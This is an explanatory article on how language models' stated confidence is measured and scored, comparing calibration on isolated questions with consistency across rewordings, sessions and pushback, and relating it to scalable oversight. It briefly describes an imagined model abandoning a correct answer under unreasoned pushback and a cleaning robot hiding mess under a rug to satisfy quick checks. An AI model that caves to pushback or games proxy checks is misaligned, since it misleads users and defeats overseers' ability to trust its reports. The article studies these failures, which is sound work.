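# Calibration Across Time and Paraphrase Versus Calibration on Isolated Questions

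## What a model's confidence is and why an overseer wants it

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and, after further training, answers questions in ordinary language. Its answers can come with a confidence, which is a probability that the answer, or some other claim, is correct. Statisticians have long judged such probabilities by their calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the things it calls 80% likely turn out true. Anyone can also test a language model by asking it the same question again, reworded or in a new conversation, and checking whether the probability stays the same.

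Suppose someone asks a model in what year the Suez Canal opened and requests a percentage along with the answer. They rephrase the question and ask again. They open a new session, where the model has no record of the earlier exchange, and ask a third time. Then they go back to the first conversation and type "I think that's wrong". An imaginary model might reply like this:

| How the question comes | Answer | Stated confidence |
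|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1869 | 90% |
| Rephrased | 1869 | 70% |
| In a new session | 1869 | 90% |
| After "I think that's wrong" | 1859 | 90% |

(The canal opened in 1869. Work on it began in 1859.)

An evaluator interested in isolated-question calibration keeps the reply to the plain question and ignores the rest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a whole population of predictions, so even that reply can't pass or fail alone. A model that got the canal wrong at 90% confidence could still be perfectly calibrated. The evaluator has to ask many separate questions, each once and in one wording, then take the answers given with about 90% confidence and check whether nine in ten are right. Scores such as expected calibration error summarize that comparison in one number.

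To check whether the model's confidence is consistent, an evaluator needs all four replies but not the canal's date. A model should give the same claim the same confidence when the evidence is the same. Rephrasing the question adds no evidence, so the drop to 70% is a failure. A new session adds none either, so the model was right to stay at 90%. The objection is harder to judge. It is an example of pushback, a message that doubts or contradicts the model's answer, and it gives no reason or alternative date. The person objecting may still know something, so a small change in confidence could be reasonable, but switching to 1859 at 90% is a large change in response to so little information.

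### Where the number comes from

Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least five ways. The simplest is to ask the model for it, which gives stated confidence (many papers write "verbalized confidence"). The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full answer and asks for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain), which a script then extracts and divides by 100. Besides such a number, a chat user has little to go on except hedges, refusals and other signs of doubt in the text. But the number is itself generated text, and models usually generate text by sampling at random from possible continuations, weighted by probability. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, stress that the number is therefore one of several that the same prompt could have produced.

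The weights in that lottery supply another signal, sequence likelihood. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a question $x$ and an answer made up of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(w_1\mid x)\times P(w_2\mid x,w_1)\times\cdots\times P(w_n\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{n-1}).$$

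Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens already written. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take its $n$-th root. This length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a length-normalised likelihood of about 0.71.

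Sequence likelihood needs no extra prompt, only access to the token probabilities. Its weakness is that it measures the probability of one wording, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the first US president. A model may be confident of the answer and still divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A low likelihood can therefore mean that the model is uncertain about the fact, or only that the answer can be phrased in several ways.

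P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, largely avoids this problem. The model first proposes an answer. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and that answer, and judges whether the answer is true or false. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "True", so that probability is no longer split among different phrasings of the answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to produce P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which is based on the question without any particular proposed answer.

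A probe bypasses the model's output. While processing text, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers gather the hidden states behind many answers that they have already marked right or wrong, train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, and run it on new answers. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, averages the last layer's states over the tokens of the answer, standardises the result into a vector $h$, and fits weights $v$ by logistic regression. The readout is

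$$s=\sigma(v^{\top}h),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Tran then freezes the weights, so a later change in $s$ must come from the model's state and can't come from refitting. A probe of this sort needs an answer key to train on, which is a real restriction for anyone who wants to use it where no key exists.

The last method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) defines confidence in an answer as the share of samples that match it, and gives 20 as a typical number of samples. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the share of samples that give the most common answer. Keeling and Street give the example of asking who directed *Fight Club*. If 95 of 100 replies name David Fincher, the model's confidence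 in Fincher by this measure is about 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 name Sofia Coppola and 25 name Quentin Tarantino, it is about 40%.

These percentages also depend on a setting the experimenter chooses, called temperature, which controls how evenly the lottery spreads its chances over the possible tokens. At temperatures near zero, the model gives practically the same answer every time, so agreement approaches 100% whatever the model knows. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, usually 1, with no tokens excluded from the lottery.

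It is unclear whether all five methods measure the same thing. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and current techniques might fail to track them even if they exist. Tran found that four of the signals moved differently within the same conversations, which is at least some evidence against a single underlying quantity. A supervisor doesn't need to settle the philosophical question if the number predicts mistakes, but shouldn't treat a good result for P(True) as a good result for the percentage the model states in chat.

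### Confidence in a claim and confidence in an answer

After the objection, the imaginary model answered 1859 with 90% confidence, the same confidence it had earlier given 1869. The canal opened in only one year, so if the model's probabilities are consistent, its probability for 1869 has fallen from 90% to at most 10%. Someone who compares only the reported numbers will miss this change.

The notation of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, makes it easy to see where the change hides. At turn $t$ of a conversation, given everything up to and including the user's latest message, the model produces an answer $r_t$ with confidence $c_t$. That confidence belongs to whatever $r_t$ happens to be. Let the model answer A at turn 1 and an incompatible B at turn 2, with $c_1=c_2=0.9$. Then

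$$P_2(A)\le 1-c_2=0.1.$$

Confidence in the current answer has stayed put while confidence in the claim A has fallen by at least 80 percentage points.

It can't be assumed that a model's probabilities add up. If asked about 1869 by name after switching to 1859, a model might well say 40%, which would bring the total to 130% with the 90% it gave 1859. The 10% for 1869 is therefore inferred by assuming coherence, and an evaluator who wants the actual figure has to ask about the original claim directly.

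*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) builds its method around this distinction. In the main task, the model chooses between two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers read the model's relative probabilities for the two option letters, normalized to sum to one. They can then tell the model in a second prompt that another language model, with a given accuracy, chose the other option. They track confidence in the model's first choice, even if it later switches, and treat confidence in its final choice as a separate variable.

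Someone deciding whether to act on a model's latest reply wants to know how likely it is to be right, so the relevant number is the model's confidence in its current answer. Confidence consistency is about claims, so a test of it has to keep the claim fixed.

The same claim can also be presented to a model as its own or as someone else's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares two prompts that do this. One presents a multiple-choice option as the model's own earlier reply and asks how confident it is in "your answer". The other puts the same option in the user's message and asks about "the answer". Because the question and option are the same in both, a gap between the two confidence ratings would reflect who appears to have given the answer.

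### Steady answers and steady confidence

A model can also give the same answer twice with different confidence. The imaginary model answered 1869 to both wordings of the canal question, with 90% confidence the first time and 70% the second. A test that compared only the answers would record perfect agreement.

A model's answers can also change while its confidence stays the same. Suppose a model gives 1869 and 1859 a probability of 50% each and samples its answer from those probabilities. It will answer 1869 in about half of all sessions and 1859 in the other half. That even split may fairly reflect the information it has. It would be a mistake for the model to report 90% confidence in whichever year it sampled.

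*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) separates consistent confidence from consistent answers by writing confidence as a function $c=f(y,x,t)$ of the answer $y$, the question $x$ and the prompt $t$. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues vary the prompt and compare confidence only across replies that mean the same thing, so any remaining difference is in the confidence. They exclude agreement among sampled answers from the comparison because it already summarizes how answers vary. For that signal, the two kinds of consistency are nearly the same. Confidence falls when answers vary within one wording, and it is consistent when the same share of samples agree, say 18 out of 20, under every wording.

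Both kinds of consistency are attractive in practice because an overseer can often check them without knowing the correct answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in general form in *Position*. They define consistency as a relation between responses. If two inputs are related, for instance as paraphrases, the outputs should be related in a corresponding way. Each reply may look sensible when read alone, and the failure appears only when someone compares several.

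### Scalable oversight

A model's confidence is valuable when its answers are difficult or impossible to check. Someone who can look up a fact about the Suez Canal has little use for the model's confidence about it. Overseers often can't check answers so easily, which is why they need scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI work that is too abundant or too difficult for people to check directly.

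The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which uses the running example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has that much time for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can satisfy those signals by hiding a mess under the rug. The problem in this version is how best to use limited human attention.

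Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasize the difficulty of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. They borrow an example in which people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and adds that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

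An overseer can use a model's confidence to choose which outputs people check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that checking every action of a very powerful model will cost too much, even where people can determine whether an action is acceptable. A reviewer who receives 1,000 answers a day and has time for 50 might read the 50 with the lowest confidence. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) cites earlier work that prioritizes low-confidence outputs in this way. *The Checking Problem* (2026) treats the size of a regulated firm's human review budget as a similar choice, in which accepting more outputs automatically saves time but risks more errors.

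For this job, wrong answers need lower confidence than right ones. If the firm also releases every answer above 95% unread, the confidence levels have to be roughly accurate. If rephrasing a request can change the confidence in an answer from 90% to 70%, whether a person looks at that answer may depend on the wording.

An overseer can also use a model's confidence to judge answers that nobody can check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do safety research, their solutions may involve arguments humans cannot evaluate. Nobody can then count how many of the answers given with 90% confidence were right. An overseer can measure calibration on easier questions and hope that it carries over, or can question the model repeatedly and compare the replies, which requires no answer key. Bowman and colleagues describe a version of the second approach for medical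 advice, in which the user tries many different prompts and accepts only advice that the model gives consistently, on consistent and reasonable-sounding evidence. They warn that this won't always succeed. They say models have memorised a good deal of outdated and debunked research, and a model can repeat a debunked study's conclusion as consistently as a sound study's.

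## Calibration on isolated questions

Isolated-question calibration has a simple formal definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence $c$ it uses, a share $c$ of its answers is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c.$$

The left-hand side is a frequency over a set of questions, so a model can satisfy the equation without being helpful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Calibration also depends on the set of questions. If the same model got only 40% of a harder set right and still reported 70%, it would be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

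### Scoring ten answers

In a real test, few answers share exactly the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into bins, such as one for confidence between 80% and 90%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

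Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of those that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence.

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each confidence $c_i$ with the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2.$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is the expected score when confidence is unrelated to correctness. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it.

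Suppose a model answers ten questions, using only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Half the answers have a gap of 0.1 and half a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, each correct answer at 90% adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each correct answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total over the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. For the AUROC, pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

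### Proper scoring rules and Murphy's decomposition

The model could have reported different confidences for the same ten answers. It could have reported 60%, its overall accuracy, every time, or it could have replaced each 90% with 80% and each 60% with 40%.

| Confidences reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
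| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

By ECE, the constant 60% is perfect, although it is the least informative of the three. By the Brier score it is the worst. The reason is that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can't expect to do better by reporting anything other than the probability it believes. Let $q$ be the true probability that an answer is correct and $p$ the reported one. The expected penalty is

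$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change the $q(1-q)$ term of the expected penalty, and the other term, $(p-q)^2$, is zero only when the reported probability $p$ equals the forecaster's belief $q$. Someone who is 70% sure but reports 90% raises their expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25. The rule is strictly proper because only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty.

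ECE has no such guarantee. Honest reports bring it to zero in the long run, but so does reporting the model's average accuracy for every answer, which discards all information about which answers are doubtful. In practice, some methods fitted on labelled answers have reached a near-zero ECE by flattening the scores. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which compares ways of estimating confidence, doesn't highlight the best ECE in two of its tables for this reason.

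A logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a quiz game that gives language models practice in stating confidence. On a question with four options, an answer given with 90% confidence gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99% confidence, the gain rises to only 60 points, while the loss rises to 187.

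A scoring rule with equal rewards and penalties at each level of confidence is not strictly proper, although Fang and colleagues say it is. Suppose someone reports confidence $p$ but believes their answer has probability $q$ of being right. If a right answer gains $s(p)$ points and a wrong one loses the same number, their expected score is $(2q-1)\,s(p)$. Anyone who is more than 50% sure then does best by reporting whichever confidence has the largest $s(p)$.

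The Brier score mixes several things together, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to separate them. His *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Group the answers by confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $o_k$, and let $\bar o$ be the accuracy over all $N$ answers. Then

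$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(c_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the calibration part. In spite of its name it is a penalty, and zero is best. Resolution is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score that the constant forecast $\bar o$ would get. In the ten-answer example the three terms are 0.025, 0.04 and 0.24, and 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 gives back the 0.225. (The split is exact only if all answers in a group have the same confidence. Bins that mix different confidences leave a remainder.)

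Moving from 90% and 60% to 80% and 40% removes the reliability penalty and leaves resolution unchanged. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, say that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but can't improve resolution. The correction needs an answer key, and here it uses the same ten answers that it improves. A developer would have to fit it on old questions and hope that it also suits new ones. To improve resolution, the forecaster has to know more. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) states more generally that all proper scores can be split in this way and that being better informed improves the resolution term.

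### An estimator that ignores the answer

Even a good Brier score and a good AUROC together don't show that a confidence estimate has anything to do with the answer it accompanies. Xia and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation. They create 100,000 imaginary questions and give each a difficulty $d$, drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1. Every question gets ten answers, each of which is correct with probability $1-d$. They then compare four ways of assigning confidence:

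| Confidence assigned to an answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if it is correct, 0 if it is wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| $1-d$, whatever the answer is | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 with probability $1-d$, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second estimator bases its confidence only on how hard the question is. If six of the ten answers to a question are right and four are wrong, all ten get the same confidence. It still scores well on all three measures because some questions are much easier than others. Correct answers come mostly from easy questions, where confidence is high, and wrong answers come mostly from hard questions, where it is low. In Murphy's decomposition, reliability is essentially zero, uncertainty is 0.25, and the differences between questions give a resolution of about 0.083, so the Brier score is about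 0.17.

A method that ignores the answer can still be useful, so Xia and colleagues go a little far in concluding that it is uninformative in practice. A reviewer with time for 50 answers out of 1,000 would do well to start with the hardest questions, and an AUROC of 0.83 is a real help in finding them, although the simulation assumes exact knowledge of difficulty, which no real model has. The method can't help a reader decide whether to believe 1869 or 1859 when a model has given both, because its AUROC among answers to the same question is exactly 0.5.

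A model with an AUROC of 0.83 may be recognizing its own mistakes or only recognizing hard questions. An isolated-question test can't separate these two abilities because it keeps one answer per question, so it doesn't measure the confidence a different answer to the same question would have received. Xia and colleagues propose to measure the difference by comparing confidence across several answers to the same question.

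### Choices that change the score

A model's ECE depends partly on where the evaluator sets the bin edges. If four of the five answers at 60% had been correct instead of two, the model would be overconfident by 10 points in one bin and underconfident by 20 in the other, for an ECE of 0.15. With all ten answers in a single bin, these errors would partly cancel. The average confidence would be 75% and the accuracy 80%, for an ECE of 0.05.

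Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because a bin with few answers can show a gap even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives three answers at 80%, the share correct can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the gap is at least 13 points. Small tests therefore tend to make well-calibrated models look worse than they are. There is also no standard way to choose bins. Xia and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into each bin, while *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, with the Brier score as its main measure.

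The mix of questions matters at least as much. ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, with 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Nearly all the models were well calibrated on arithmetic. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to report 25% confidence, as if guessing blindly among four options, but were right considerably more often. The same models would have scored differently on a benchmark with twice as much arithmetic and no unknowable questions.

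A model's confidence can seem to track correctness on one set of questions but not on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash two small sets. On the 24 questions in one set, its confidence tended to rise with correctness (rank correlation 0.55, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.80). On the 12 in the other, it reported 100% confidence eleven times and 95% once, but automatic marking found only eight answers correct. Oliveira also changed the confidence scale from 1–10 to 0–100, so the questions may not fully explain the difference. With so few questions, this is only an illustration.

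Evaluators must also choose which signal to use as the model's confidence. Fang and colleagues tested several on o3-mini, an OpenAI model, and averaged the results over three benchmarks. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.101 and an AUROC of 0.720. Agreement among five samples did better on both, with 0.088 and 0.744. When the model first received a record of its own results in the quiz game and a request to reason step by step, its stated confidence had the lowest ECE of all the methods, 0.087, but also the lowest AUROC, 0.684. The choice of method can therefore depend on which score the evaluator uses.

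Which confidence signal works better can also depend on the model. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, agreement among ten samples beat stated confidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an ECE of 0.075 against 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.810 against 0.785. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence was clearly better, with an ECE of 0.025 against 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.851 against 0.749. A claim that a model is well calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies which signal was used.

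All these scores depend on marking each answer right or wrong. This is easy for multiple choice and harder for free text, where an answer can be partly right and a second language model often marks it. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, switched to better grading models for its main index, and scores rose slightly.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. However, most refusals on the book questions were over copyright, so the 25% assigned to them has little to do with the model's own confidence.

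Mistakes in the answer key can also raise the measured calibration error. Oliveira asked who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named Robert B. Laughlin, Horst L. Störmer and Daniel C. Tsui, with 100% confidence. The key had Laughlin's name without the "B.", so the automatic scorer marked the answer wrong. This added 1 to the sum of squared errors, or 0.083 to the average over 12 questions.

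Errors in the answer key distort the scores of strong models most. If a model is always right and always reports 99% confidence, but 5% of the key is wrong, the model will appear to be 95% accurate and have an ECE of 0.04. Its AUROC will be 0.5, and no honest improvement in its confidence could raise that figure, because all its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. As models get more questions right, such errors will make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes unless the keys improve too.

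### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, researchers had found that language models are often reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text, but become less so when developers train them further to give answers people rate highly. OpenAI documented this for GPT-4 in 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the documents of nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They offer this as an illustration and warn that they may have missed isolated cases.

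System cards, which laboratories publish alongside new models, contain related evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, in cases that users had flagged. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently despite some other sign that it was unsure. This suggests overconfidence, but it doesn't show how often the answers were right.

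Most calibration figures therefore come from outside the laboratories. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models through ConfidenceBench three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, at 0.367. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored slightly worse, 0.121, at high effort.

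A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, got a Brier score of 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues take this as a sign that leading models can match a person at calibration, but Murphy's decomposition suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the volunteer's score mostly by knowing more answers. The volunteer got 70.5% of the answers right and Gemini got 82.7%, so their uncertainty terms, the Brier scores they would get by reporting their own overall accuracy every time, are about 0.208 and 0.143. The volunteer's stated confidence cut that score roughly in half, and Gemini's cut it by a little over a quarter. One volunteer is too few to generalize about people, but the example shows why a Brier score shouldn't be used as a measure of calibration when accuracies differ.

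ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports both for stated confidence, in three sets of results. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) does the same for four smaller or cheaper models, averaged over three collections of math problems.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Source |
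|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.025–0.075 | 0.67–0.85 | *Confidence Comes from Experience* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.076–0.222 | 0.66–0.81 | *Confidence Comes from Experience* |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.087–0.316 | 0.67–0.81 | *Confidence Comes from Experience* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.117–0.391 | 0.62–0.79 | *Confidence Comes from Experience* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.136 | 0.69 | *When Words Fall Short* |
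| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.150 | 0.56 | *When Words Fall Short* |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.181 | 0.64 | *When Words Fall Short* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.300 | 0.58 | *When Words Fall Short* |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the best calibrated of these models by a wide margin, with an ECE that never exceeds 0.075. Its discrimination between right and wrong answers is less impressive. In the set where its ECE was 0.075, its AUROC was 0.67, so in roughly a third of comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one, the wrong answer had at least as much confidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash had twice the ECE in the same set but a better AUROC, 0.75. An overseer choosing between the two would have to decide whether accurate confidence percentages or accurate ranking matters more for the job.

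On the mathematics questions, each of the four models has a Brier score almost equal to its ECE (0.150 and 0.150 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.137 and 0.136 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The two scores would be identical for a model that always reported 100% confidence, because both would equal its error rate. The AUROCs are a little above 0.5, so the models' confidence must have varied somewhat, but probably not by much. If so, the reported percentages gave readers little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

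*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, and found that the latest generation's verdicts agree better with their stated confidence. Newer models seem more coherent in this respect, which is encouraging, but they can still be wrong far more often than their stated confidence implies.

None of this settles whether a model will decline to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, where most benchmarks reward guessing. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct:

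$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so wide knowledge and frequent guessing can occur together. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

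The test's net score appears to be the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Carbon scores higher because the test subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A user who could easily check the answers might well prefer Fable, which got more right.

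Guessing can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% in November, but this may not mean that it guesses more than its predecessor, because the test's questions changed in October. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models hadn't changed. The new questions should affect the hallucination rate less than accuracy, since the rate excludes correct answers, but the September and November figures still aren't strictly comparable.

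A perfectly calibrated model can also have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, like that of the $1-d$ estimator in the simulation. If it answers only when it is more than 50% sure, it will get 37.5% of the questions right and 12.5% wrong and leave half unanswered, for a hallucination rate of 20%. If it answers everything and reports its true confidence each time, the rate is 100%. The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in both cases, and only its threshold for answering differs.

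## Why neither calibration nor consistency implies the other

A model that reports 95% confidence in every claim is perfectly consistent, because its confidence is the same in every wording and session, but it can still be badly calibrated. If only half the claims are true, its ECE is 0.45 and its Brier score is 0.4525, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 50%.

A calibrated model can also be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives its confidence in eight claims, each worded two ways. Claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 are true.

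| Claim | True? | Wording one | Wording two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | Yes | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | No | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | Yes | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | No | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 | No | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | No | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Under each wording, the model assigns 75% confidence to four claims, of which three are true, and 25% to the other four, of which one is true. Its ECE is therefore 0 under both wordings. Its Brier score is also the same, at 0.1875, because six claims have a penalty of 0.0625 and two have a penalty of 0.5625. Yet from the first wording to the second, the model's confidence falls from 75% to 25% on claim 3 and rises from 25% to 75% on claim 5.

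No isolated-question score can reveal this, because such scores use only the confidences and outcomes, and the two wordings produce the same ones in a different order. Replacing each of the eight claims with a thousand similar ones would leave every figure the same, so the small number of claims isn't the problem either.

Two calibrated forecasters can disagree all the time. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, yet their forecasts are always 50 points apart. The first has the better Brier score, 0 against 0.25. In the eight-claim example, the two wordings have equal Brier scores, so the scores give no reason to prefer either.

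### What inconsistency costs

Inconsistent confidence does have a measurable cost. Take a single claim with outcome $z$ (1 if true, 0 if false). Let $c_1,\dots,c_M$ be the model's confidence in it under $M$ wordings, and let $\bar c$ be their average. Each error splits into two parts:

$$c_m-z=(c_m-\bar c)+(\bar c-z).$$

Now square both sides and average over the wordings. The cross term is $2(\bar c-z)$ times the average of $c_m-\bar c$, which is zero, so

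$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(c_m-z)^2=(\bar c-z)^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(c_m-\bar c)^2.$$

For any claim, the average Brier score over its wordings equals the Brier score of the average confidence plus the variance in confidence between wordings. The equality therefore also holds when these quantities are averaged over any set of claims.

In the eight-claim example, the averaged confidences have a Brier score of 0.1719. Claims 3 and 5 each have a variance of 0.0625 and the other six have none, so the average variance is 0.0156. The sum is 0.1719 + 0.0156 = 0.1875, as expected. The average variance is small even though the model changed its confidence by 50 points on a quarter of the claims.

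Averaging always beats the typical wording, but it may not beat the best one. On claim 3, the penalty is 0.0625 under wording one, 0.5625 under wording two and 0.25 for the average, so someone who used wording one would have done better without averaging.

Averaging also has a surprising effect on calibration:

| Averaged confidence | Claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1, 2, 4 | 67% | 8 points |
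| 50% | 3, 5 | 100% | 50 points |
| 25% | 6, 7, 8 | 0% | 25 points |

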